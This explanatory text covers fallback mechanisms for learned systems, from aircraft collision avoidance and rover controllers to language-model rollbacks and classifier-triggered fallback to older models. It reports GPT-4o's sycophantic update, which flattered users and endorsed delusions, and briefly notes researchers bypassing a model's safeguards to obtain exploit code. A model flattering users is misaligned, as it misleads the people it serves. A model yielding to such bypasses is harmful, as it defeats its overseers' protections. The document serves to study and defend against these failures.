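The system tries the steps in this order until one succeeds. Stopping is always possible if the designers' assumptions hold, so it provides the safety. The other steps mainly help the robot resume its task. Calling a human last makes sense for a robot that is standing still, because the person has time to understand the situation. An aircraft would need a different first step, such as steady level flight, which is safe only while the sky ahead is clear. The check should also cover reversing, since somebody may have stepped behind the robot.

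Zhong and colleagues tested the design on ten simulated tasks, with 600 attempts for each version of the system:

| Version | Task completed | Collision | Robot became stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple check for collisions one step ahead | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full check, including room to brake | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full check and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

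The full check prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. The learned ranking, which orders the movements that pass the check, helped the robot succeed more often and use the fallback less. Some collisions remained even in simulation, and the researchers have not tested the system on a real robot. They limit their guarantee to hazards that the robot's model represents.

### Collision advice from a very large table

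Researchers have built a fallback for aircraft collision avoidance that gives the specified answer wherever they found the primary model to be wrong. Their work concerns ACAS X, a family of systems that detect a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advise a manoeuvre to avoid it. ACAS Xa tells the pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, ACAS Xa gained approval for European airspace in March 2025 and is replacing the older system as airlines renew their onboard electronics.

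ACAS X takes its advice from a table that engineers calculate in advance. Julian and Kochenderfer explain the method. The engineers first divide all possible encounters into a finite number of states. Each state combines quantities such as the distance to the intruder, its direction, the time left and the previous advisory. They set a penalty for a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and others for alerts and for reversing earlier advice. A program then calculates a score *Q* for every advisory *a* in every state *s* by repeating this step until the scores settle:

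*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*R* is the immediate reward or penalty, and *T* is the probability that the advisory leads to state *s*′ one second later. The sum covers all possible next states, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory in each. The factor *γ* gives later events less weight. In each state, the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

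The full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, estimates that even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 gibibytes (GiB) of memory to install. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

A neural network can approximate the table in much less space. Julian and Kochenderfer made two simplified, open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. For turns, networks totalling 442 kilobytes replaced a 40.6-megabyte table and gave the correct advisory 97.9 percent of the time. For climbs and descents, 103 kilobytes of networks replaced a 1.22-gigabyte table and were correct 94.9 percent of the time, although these networks left out the intruder's vertical speed.

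The remaining errors may or may not cause a collision, and proofs about the networks alone give mixed results:

- Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice at once and an intruder that flew straight. They worked backwards from collisions, one second at a time, and found encounters in which the networks still let the aircraft collide.
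- Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, proved a similar set of networks safe for 90.3 percent of the starting states they considered. The other 9.7 percent may also be safe, but the method could not show it.
- Julian and Kochenderfer proved both of their own systems safe under tight limits on how the aircraft could move. For turns, the proof failed when they relaxed the limits slightly. Networks retrained to alert more often tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

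Clavière and colleagues suggested switching to a more robust controller in any encounter that their proof did not cover. Another solution, called a Safety Net, stores the correct advisory for every state in which the network gives a different one.

### How a Safety Net gives advice

To build a Safety Net, software runs the network on every state in the original table and compares its advisory with the table's. Wherever the two differ, the software copies the table's advisory into a second, much smaller table. Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, proposed a general file format for such tables and ways to search them quickly. In flight, the system would repeat these steps once a second:

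1. It measures the encounter, including the distance, direction and heading of the intruder.
2. It selects the network and the small table that match the previous advisory. For turns, the choice also depends on the time until the two aircraft are closest.
3. It rounds the other measurements to the nearest grid point, meaning the nearest combination of values in the original table.
4. It looks for this grid point in the small table.
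5. If the grid point is there, the system issues the stored advisory.
6. If not, it runs the network on the rounded measurements and issues the advisory with the highest score.

Suppose the intruder is 6,200 feet away at an angle of 31 degrees. In the turn system of Christensen and colleagues, the nearest grid values are 7,000 feet and 27 degrees. If the original table advises a strong left turn at that point and the network advises a strong right, the small table contains "strong left", and the system issues it without running the network. On a workstation, each decision averaged 20 microseconds for turns and 46 for climbs and descents, far below the one second available.

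This design checks each input against a list of the network's known errors, so it needs no environment model. The check happens before the network runs, because the input alone determines whether the network's answer would be wrong. At the grid points, the check produces no false alarms and misses no errors.

The small table meets most of the requirements for a fallback. It can issue every advisory that the network can, it does not depend on the network, and the system consults it at every decision. But the table and the network use the same measurements. If the sensors report the wrong distance, the system looks up the wrong grid point, and a correct table entry doesn't help.

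### Between the grid points

A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so the value of the guarantee depends on how the network behaves between grid points. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) sought a guarantee over whole regions by dividing the possible encounters into boxes whose corners were grid points of the table. For each box, verification software worked out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside. The box passed if the table gave each of those advisories at one or more of the corners. Boxes that failed went into the Safety Net.

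The two selected networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases. A fast verification program took about 15 minutes per network, and slower programs then needed two to three days for the boxes it left undecided. Allowing for different aircraft speeds would have required nearly 37 billion boxes, so Damour and colleagues fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft at the same altitude, which reduced the number to 304,000. They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, but that does not prove anything about other speeds.

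Christensen and colleagues tested only the grid points. Because there are finitely many, they could compare the network with the table at every point, for every previous advisory. Between grid points, the system gives the advice for the nearest one. Its behaviour is therefore predictable everywhere, but nobody has shown that the advice is right for the aircraft's actual position. In the example, the system treats an intruder at 6,200 feet as if it were 800 feet further away, which is two seconds of flight if the two aircraft are approaching head-on at 200 feet per second each. The grid distances are 25 feet apart at very close range and 8,000 feet apart at the far end.

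The original system instead interpolates, blending the scores of neighbouring grid points. Near a boundary between "left" and "right", blending and rounding to the nearest grid point can give opposite advice. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) cites earlier simulations in which rounding gave effective advice. This is encouraging, but simulations cover only some encounters. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee over whole regions to future work.

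Rounding a network's inputs makes verification much simpler. Bak and Tran point out that software can then verify the network, whatever its size or internal structure, by running the network on every possible rounded input. This works only if there are few of them.

### The memory saved

The networks of Christensen and colleagues gave the correct advisory at more than 97 percent of grid points on average, so the small tables had to store only the rest. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), and 1,024 MiB make one GiB:

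| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct advisory from the network | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the small tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both totals would fit on current hardware. They are about eight times smaller for turns and five times smaller for climbs and descents than the tables Julian and Kochenderfer reported for the same simplified systems. They are also about 860 and 18 times smaller than 4 GiB, but that figure is for a version of the real ACAS X, not the simplified systems that the Safety Nets cover.

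Even this comparison is generous to the Safety Nets, because the tables store a score for every advisory and the Safety Nets provide only the best one. A plain list of the best advisories, with one byte for each grid point, would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. Both lists are smaller than their corresponding Safety Nets, so the networks save no memory at this scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but the networks for turns alone already take more than 2 MiB.

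Discarding the scores also has a disadvantage. According to Julian and Kochenderfer, ACAS X uses them to choose an advisory when several intruders are nearby.

The savings could be greater for the real system, whose table is far larger. The simplified turn system fixes both aircraft's speeds, and each of its 40 parts has 53,792 grid points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion. They warn that a full-scale Safety Net would also be considerably larger than theirs, but do not estimate its size. The study therefore shows that the method works, but not that a full-scale version would fit on an aircraft.

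### Why few other systems can use this method

A Safety Net requires a complete specification, meaning the right answer for every input. In collision avoidance the table provides one, so software can find every disagreement at the grid points before takeoff. Clavière and colleagues note that such a specification is usually unavailable for a neural network. Most networks learn from examples, and their designers hope they will also handle new inputs well. For instance, nobody can list every image a car's camera might record, with the correct position of each pedestrian.

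Unusually, the learned model is therefore a compressed copy of the fallback table and can at best equal it. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake but is reasonable here because the networks only have to memorise a known table.

The specification can also have faults. Julian and Kochenderfer calculate the table by weighing the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of alerting, so it does not rule out every collision. When they allowed for pilots taking up to three seconds to respond, their analysis of the climb-and-descend networks could no longer rule out collisions, because the networks kept reversing their advice. A rule against repeated reversals solved the problem. A Safety Net reproduces the table's advice, including any weakness of this kind.

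### The case for certification

Aviation authorities normally expect developers to show that each piece of software meets its requirements. This is difficult for a learned model, because testing a sample of inputs gives little evidence about the rest. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that sets objectives for developers. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets several of them by design.

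One objective is to set measurable limits on how much worse a network might perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Statistical methods usually give limits too loose to be useful for large networks. With a Safety Net, the software has tested every grid point and corrected every error, so the number of wrong advisories there is zero. Other objectives require developers to test the trained network against its requirements, and to test it again once it is part of the complete system. The comparison with the table serves as both tests. A poor network can also pass, because the small table corrects all its errors, but that table will be larger and need more memory.

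This is the researchers' reading of the guidance, not a decision by EASA. It also assumes that the grid fairly represents real encounters, since some objectives concern the whole range of operating conditions. In June 2026 EASA proposed a new version that splits the objective on new inputs into an estimate beforehand and a check afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say the comparison with the table satisfies the check, but the statistical limits for large networks are still too loose for the estimate.

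Damour and colleagues argued that because the authorities already recognise the table as part of the standard for ACAS Xu, a system that provably gives the same advice should be acceptable too. Because nobody can trace how a network reaches its answers, they developed simulations, as well as the proof, to compare the new system with the original table in operation. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, applied the argument to a draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation, and cautioned that parts of the argument might have to change once the standard was final.

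## Keeping earlier, vetted weights to fall back to

A language model has no simple algorithm to fall back to, because no table or hand-written program can hold a conversation or summarise a contract. But it usually has a predecessor, and an organisation that keeps the predecessor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that a model's behaviour depends on) can run it again. Nobody can prove the old model safe either, but people have reason to trust it because it has passed tests and, often, months of use.

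### From passing tests to taking over

*Vetted weights* are weights that passed a stated set of tests. For software that tracks pedestrians, the tests might use 10,000 recorded street scenes and set limits on the share of pedestrians missed and on response time. Engineers should set the pass marks before they see any results, because they may be tempted to lower a mark that a promising version narrowly missed. They should also record the conditions the tests covered, since weights tested only on dry roads in daylight have not been vetted for snow.

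Engineers need to store the preprocessing code and settings together with the weights. Suppose the data centre's old controller learned from temperatures in Fahrenheit, and the current software supplies Celsius. If engineers restore only the weights, the old controller will treat a hall at 27°C as if it were at 27°F, which is below freezing, and turn off the cooling. For a language model, the settings include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It also helps to store a few dozen inputs with their original outputs. If the restored model gives different outputs, some of the weights, code or settings are missing or have changed.

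Some systems need the old model sooner than others. Reading 200 gigabytes of weights from a disk at 5 gigabytes per second takes 40 seconds, which is fast enough for a controller that decides every five minutes but too slow for a moving car. The car has to keep both models in memory, which leaves less room for the primary model. Any such system also needs a setting that can send one request, a share of requests or all requests to the old model without a software update.

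Before the new version returns, engineers should reproduce the fault and add a test for it to the vetting set. The corrected version must then pass that test and all the earlier ones. Without the added test, a later version could bring the same fault back.

### One request, all requests or none

Suppose a new version handles a million requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to 1,000 of them. If a check can recognise those answers, the system can fall back for them alone and keep using the better model for the other 999,000 requests. Otherwise, the only remedy is rollback, which sends every request to the older model. Rollback also suits a fault that makes every output slightly worse, since no single output then looks wrong enough to reject.

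Developers use shadow deployment to look for faults in a new version before they affect users. The old version keeps handling requests while the new one receives copies of them, and software records the new outputs without using them. This roughly doubles the computing required. It also can't show how the surroundings would react to the new outputs. If a driving model running in the shadow outputs a command to brake, the car doesn't brake, so developers can't see what the driver behind would have done. They often follow shadow deployment with a trial on a small share of live requests. After the release, they can run the old version in the shadow to confirm that it still works.

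### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

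To train such a model, developers have it write replies, score them with several reward signals and adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and memory about each user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. In its first, simpler explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

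Before release, the update's results on stored test questions generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and did not name sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update despite the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

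People raised the alarm. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April the company was convinced there was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. This took about 24 hours because the engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The old version was fully restored about four days after the release was complete, and the company changed nothing for roughly the first two.

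OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It would give some updates to volunteers first, and would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The version that OpenAI restored hadn't passed a release test for sycophancy either, because no such test existed. Its advantage was its record in use. Passing tests doesn't rule out faults that nobody tested for, so a version's vetting record should also include how long it has been in service without serious complaints.

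### What a built-in check could have tested

Neither of OpenAI's accounts credits an automatic check with finding the problem. A check on single replies would have struggled, because "that's a great idea" is sometimes true. But it can't be true of nearly every idea that millions of people have, so a check could have examined many replies together. At least three such tests would have been practical:

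- **Planted flaws.** Engineers write 500 business plans, each with a serious mistake, such as a missing cost. If the old version recommends 50 of them and the new one 200, they stop the release.
- **Change of author.** The model judges the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. A kinder verdict on the user's plan indicates flattery, and nobody needs to know how good the plan is.
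- **Pressure.** The model answers a factual question correctly, and the user objects without giving a reason. The test counts how often the model abandons the correct answer.

All three tests require someone to have already thought of sycophancy, as OpenAI's staff had. A broader check would run the old and new versions on the same requests and report any large change, such as in how often they agree with the user. The change may be an improvement, but someone would have to explain it before the release went ahead. User ratings could not have replaced these tests, because the people in the trial liked the new version.

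Automatic fallback is easier when a system can measure its own performance. Microsoft's SOL framework, published in 2022, was designed for learned programs that help run cloud servers, and it returns to safe defaults when a newly trained model performs badly. A fixed default is a sensible replacement because the new model has no record in service. A server can also measure a slowdown within moments, whereas the harm from a flattering answer may appear weeks later in someone's life, where the system can't measure it.

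### Sending flagged requests to an older model

In 2026 two large developers used older models as a fallback for individual requests, to prevent misuse rather than to correct wrong answers. Their newer models were so capable in certain fields that a malicious user could have done serious harm with correct answers. An older model is a good fallback in this case because it is less capable.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Automatic monitors looked for suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic but warned that legitimate security professionals might be affected while it adjusted the monitors. Under its rules for outside software that uses its more recent models, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access if suspicious activity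 passes a set level, and requests then return an error.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a similar mechanism, which falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers, which are separate learned models, trigger the fallback when they detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Like the language model in the air-taxi example, these classifiers are learned checkers rather than plausibility checks. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal.

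The best fallback depends on the topic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes risky biology requests to Opus 5 but risky cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is not considered dangerous enough in biology to need a fallback there, but it too passes risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic made its first classifiers very broad, and they produced many false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback to the older model. Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users because almost every biology question triggered one. In August the company retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules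 about harmless uses, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly stay with Fable, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. In November, Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

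The fallback allowed Anthropic to release the model earlier. The company says waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users in other fields benefited from the earlier release, while biologists got a model that was often no better for their work than the one they already had.

### What users lose

The most obvious loss is quality, since a weaker model writes the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation also stays with the older model until the user switches back, so one false alarm early in a long task can leave the older model doing the rest of the work. Switching back may trigger the classifier again if the flagged message is still in the conversation. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so a document the user didn't write can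 cause the switch.

Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can reword it or send it to an older model themselves. Anthropic charges separately for the older model's answer, and in some categories, including biology, it also charges for the blocked request. Developers who build Claude into their own software get no fallback unless they set one up. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes two ways to do so, one on Anthropic's servers and one in the developer's own program. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Claude Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but not Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

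Anthropic shows a notice when the model changes and labels each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. For requests about building the most advanced language models, it had first planned to make the answers worse without telling the user, according to Understanding AI. Researchers objected strongly, and a day after the launch the company promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 instead. It also said developers would receive a reason for each flagged request (Fortune, 2026). Visibility matters for safety as well as fairness, because a user who doesn't know that a weaker model answered can't decide to check the answer more carefully.

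Unlabelled fallbacks would also have spoiled measurements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, the system fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of tasks. The published scores blend both models' answers. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Anyone who evaluates a system with a fallback needs both, because the first measures the service a customer gets and the second measures how much of it the main model provides alone.

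### Blind spots that versions share

Falling back to an older model helps only with faults that the newer one introduced. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 worked because the excessive flattery was largely new. Successive versions can also share faults, because they usually learn from much of the same data by similar methods, and the same tests decide whether each is released. OpenAI updated GPT-4o with new rounds of the later stage of training, which starts from a model already trained on a very large amount of text. If two versions start from the same model, both may keep its mistakes.

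Suppose engineers run both versions of a model on 10,000 test cases. The new version fails on 200 of them (2 percent) and the old one on 300 (3 percent). If the failures were independent, the old version would also fail on 3 percent of those 200 cases, which is 6 cases, or 0.06 percent of the total. If the old version instead shares 60 percent of the new one's failures, both fail on 120 cases, or 1.2 percent, which is twenty times as many. The old version is right in 97 percent of all cases but in only 40 percent of those where the new version fails. Even with a perfect check, falling back to the old version would reduce the failure rate only from 2 percent to 1.2 percent.

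The 60 percent is assumed for the example, but engineers can measure the real figure by running both versions on the same cases and counting how often both fail. With 200 failures, the estimate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. Better models require more test cases. If the new version fails only once in 10,000 cases, collecting 200 failures takes two million cases. The count also omits situations that nobody thought to put in the test set, which are the ones where both versions are most likely to be untrained.

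Versions can share dangerous abilities as well as mistakes. Shortly after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including five older Claude models, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing uniquely dangerous. That is reasonable, but it also means that sending this request to Opus 4.8 removes little of the dangerous ability, so any extra protection has to come from the older model's own safeguards.

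An engineer can reduce the overlap in failures by keeping a version with different training data or a different design, instead of the most recent predecessor. That version will probably be less accurate overall. In the example, an old version that failed on 5 percent of cases but shared only a fifth of the new one's failures would leave 0.4 percent of cases unprotected, a third of the earlier figure. A fallback's accuracy on the cases the new version gets wrong matters more than its average accuracy, although the average still matters when the check raises many false alarms.

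### Weights that go out of date

Stored weights can become outdated as the world changes. A tracker trained before electric scooters became common may estimate their speed incorrectly, and a language model's weights contain no information about a law passed after its training. A version that passed its tests two years ago may therefore no longer be reliable. Engineers should retest the stored version at regular intervals, with recent cases added, and replace it when it fails. Anthropic has changed its fallback in this way. Fable's biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June 2026 and to Opus 5 by August.

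Security fixes also complicate falling back to old weights. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms during routine programming. If a company restored an old model with its original filters, it would reopen every security hole it had closed since. The old preprocessing and system prompt should therefore be restored with the old weights, but the security filters should stay current. That combination may never have run before, so the old version has to pass its tests again with the current filters. If a fix exists only in the new weights, the old version needs the same repair or must be retired.

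An older version may also be needed for reasons unrelated to the new one's behaviour. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government placed immediate export controls on it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Customers who had already tested their software with an older model could switch to it the day access was suspended, while the others had to test one during the outage.

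## Deciding when to switch and when to switch back

A company can send a flagged request to an older language model before the user sees an answer, and nothing gets worse in the meantime. But a server hall keeps warming and a car keeps moving while the software detects a fault, hands over control and waits for the fallback to take effect. Engineers of physical systems like these therefore have to work out in advance how early the fallback must take over and when the primary model may resume control.

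### Safe, recoverable and quiet states

The states of a system form three nested sets. The largest contains every state that is safe at this moment, such as any temperature below the servers' limit. Inside it are the recoverable states, from which the fallback can still keep the system safe if it takes over now. The smallest contains the states in which the check doesn't trigger the fallback and the primary model keeps control.

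An artificial pancreas, which gives insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes, shows how a state can be safe but not recoverable. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) simulated one that should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. The device cannot remove insulin once it has been given, so its fallback can only switch off the pump. Suppose a patient's glucose is at 6, but a large dose still taking effect will bring it down to 3.5. The patient is safe now, but switching off the pump can no longer keep their glucose above 4.

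An alarm at the edge of the safe set usually comes too late because the system left the recoverable set earlier. The exception is a fallback that can hold the system exactly at the limit. Al-Eryani (2026) points out in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that the recoverable set is then as large as the safe set.

### Calculating the trigger

Suppose the air in the server hall must never exceed 27°C. If the learned controller fails, the air warms by 0.5°C per minute. The thermostat program needs four minutes to halt the rise, the software takes one reading a minute, and each reading can be wrong by 0.3°C. The trigger must leave room for three things:

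- the rise while the fallback takes effect: 4 × 0.5 = 2.0°C
- the rise between two readings: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5°C
- the sensor error: 0.3°C

The system must therefore switch to the fallback when the sensor reads 27 − 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 24.2°C. In the worst case, the sensor reads just under 24.2°C when the air is at 24.5°C. By the next reading the air is at 25.0°C, the fallback starts, and the temperature peaks at 27.0°C four minutes later. In this hall, states up to 27°C are safe and states up to 25°C are recoverable, but the check triggers the fallback at any reading of 24.2°C or above.

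A trigger at 26.5°C, half a degree below the limit, would still let the air exceed the limit. The air would reach 28.5°C even with a perfect sensor and a reading at exactly the right moment, and 29.3°C with the worst sensor error and timing.

The correct trigger can be close enough to the normal temperature to cause false alarms. If the learned controller normally keeps the hall at 24°C, a sensor error of 0.3°C is enough to set one off. Engineers could lower the normal temperature, which would use more energy, or make the fallback faster. If the thermostat program needed only two minutes, the trigger would rise to 25.2°C. Taking a reading every ten seconds instead would raise the trigger only to about 24.6°C.

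A system can switch to its fallback faster if the fallback is already running. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) examines cars that run some of their driving software on a remote computer and fall back to their own. Starting the car's own planner after the alarm took 95.76 milliseconds on average, in which time a car at 20 metres per second travels 1.9 metres. The researchers then added a guarded state that comes before the dangerous one and has the planner already running at a low rate. The software then only had to raise the rate when the alarm came, which made the switch significantly faster.

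The trigger could also depend on how fast the air is warming. At 0.2°C per minute, the same calculation gives 25.7°C. But if two readings a minute apart are each wrong by up to 0.3°C, the estimated rate can be off by 0.6°C per minute, which is more than the fastest warming the engineers expect. With readings ten minutes apart, the possible error shrinks to 0.06°C per minute, but a sudden failure would go unnoticed for longer. Assuming the fastest expected rate throughout is often simpler.

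In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, Malik (2026) makes this calculation in units of time. In one example, a car's cruise control has a proof of safety for the next 19 milliseconds, but a replacement controller takes 20 milliseconds to compute and verify. Checking only whether the car is safe now would not show that the replacement will arrive too late. Malik's method therefore computes in advance, for every state, a minimum time for which the current controller will remain safe. For the hall, this is (27 − *T*) / 0.5 minutes at temperature *T*, or five minutes at 24.5°C.

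While the system runs, the software only compares the remaining time with fixed thresholds. It starts preparing a replacement when the remaining time falls to the handover time plus two reading intervals. One interval may pass before the software detects this, and the other must remain when the replacement takes over. If only one interval remains and no replacement is ready, the software switches to a final fallback, which Malik assumes takes effect instantly. A cooling plant can't switch instantly, so the hall's four minutes would have to count as handover time. The extra interval would then lower the trigger by another half degree, to 23.7°C.

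All these margins rely on sensor readings that no one has tampered with. Al-Eryani proved that an attacker who controls enough of the readings can make a safe state and an unsafe state look identical.

### Looking one step ahead

At each step, the software applies the rule of Sha's Simplex architecture by predicting the state that the proposed command would produce one step later. If that state is not recoverable, the software discards the command and switches to the fallback.

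Phan and colleagues describe a small simulated rover that makes decisions ten times a second. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s and it brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop from full speed. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the designers add 0.01 metres for objects that stick out between its distance sensors. At full speed, a state is therefore recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

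Suppose the rover is driving straight at an obstacle 0.45 metres away, and the primary model outputs a command to continue at full speed. The current state is recoverable, so a rule that checked only that state would accept the command. But one step later the rover would be 0.37 metres from the obstacle and unable to stop in time, so the Simplex rule rejects the command and the fallback brakes.

For a predictable system, the software can simulate the next step. If the result is uncertain, it has to calculate every state the system might reach. The software can do less computation by shrinking the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one step, and switching as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. This is more cautious, because it also rejects commands that would have moved the system away from danger.

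A trigger that is too cautious wastes the primary model's abilities, so measuring how early the trigger acts is useful. Damare, Roy and colleagues measured this on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. A learned controller had to keep the voltage from the solar panels within 3 percent of 480 volts. To find the recoverable states, they used a *barrier certificate*, a formula that is negative in every unsafe state. If its value is above zero when the fallback takes over, it stays above zero from then on.

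Every 3.2 milliseconds, the software estimates the formula's value one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible error. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over. The software also switches to the fallback if any quantity comes too close to the edge of the range where the error limit holds.

Damare and colleagues tested the trigger with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2 steps on average, and the switch came after 127.4. A margin of about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, reduces performance very little. This short margin is enough because the fallback acts within milliseconds, whereas the thermostat program in the hall needs four minutes.

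### Switching back and learning from rejected actions

In Sha's original design, the fallback stays in charge until a person re-enables the primary model. One bad command can therefore cost hours of performance. Phan and colleagues changed this in a design called Neural Simplex, which returns control automatically and retrains the primary model in the meantime:

1. When the check rejects an action, the fallback takes over. The software adds the action to the primary model's training examples, with a large penalty.
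2. While the fallback is in charge, the primary model runs in the shadow. At each step it proposes an action, and the software simulates what that action would have done and adjusts the model's weights.
3. The primary model takes over again when the system is far enough from the switching boundary. Alternatively, the software can simulate the next several steps and return control if the check would accept all of the model's actions.

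The rover's fallback brakes to a stop, turns in a random safe direction and drives on. The primary model takes control again when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance at which the fallback takes over when the rover is at full speed. The rover needs at least five steps to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the check cannot reject another action immediately.

In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the fallback took over in 456 and was in charge for about 71,000 steps, each of which produced one update to the weights. Phan and colleagues then tested successive versions of the primary model alone, from the same 1,000 starting points:

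| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Continuing the original training with 3 million more examples helped less than these 71,000 updates. Retraining in service concentrates on situations the rover encounters. But the 12 obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the table shows mainly that the rover learned this course better. Even after retraining, the model proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, so it still needed the check.

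The artificial pancreas improved even more. Its fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. However, Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained this model, so it had more room to improve than a carefully trained one.

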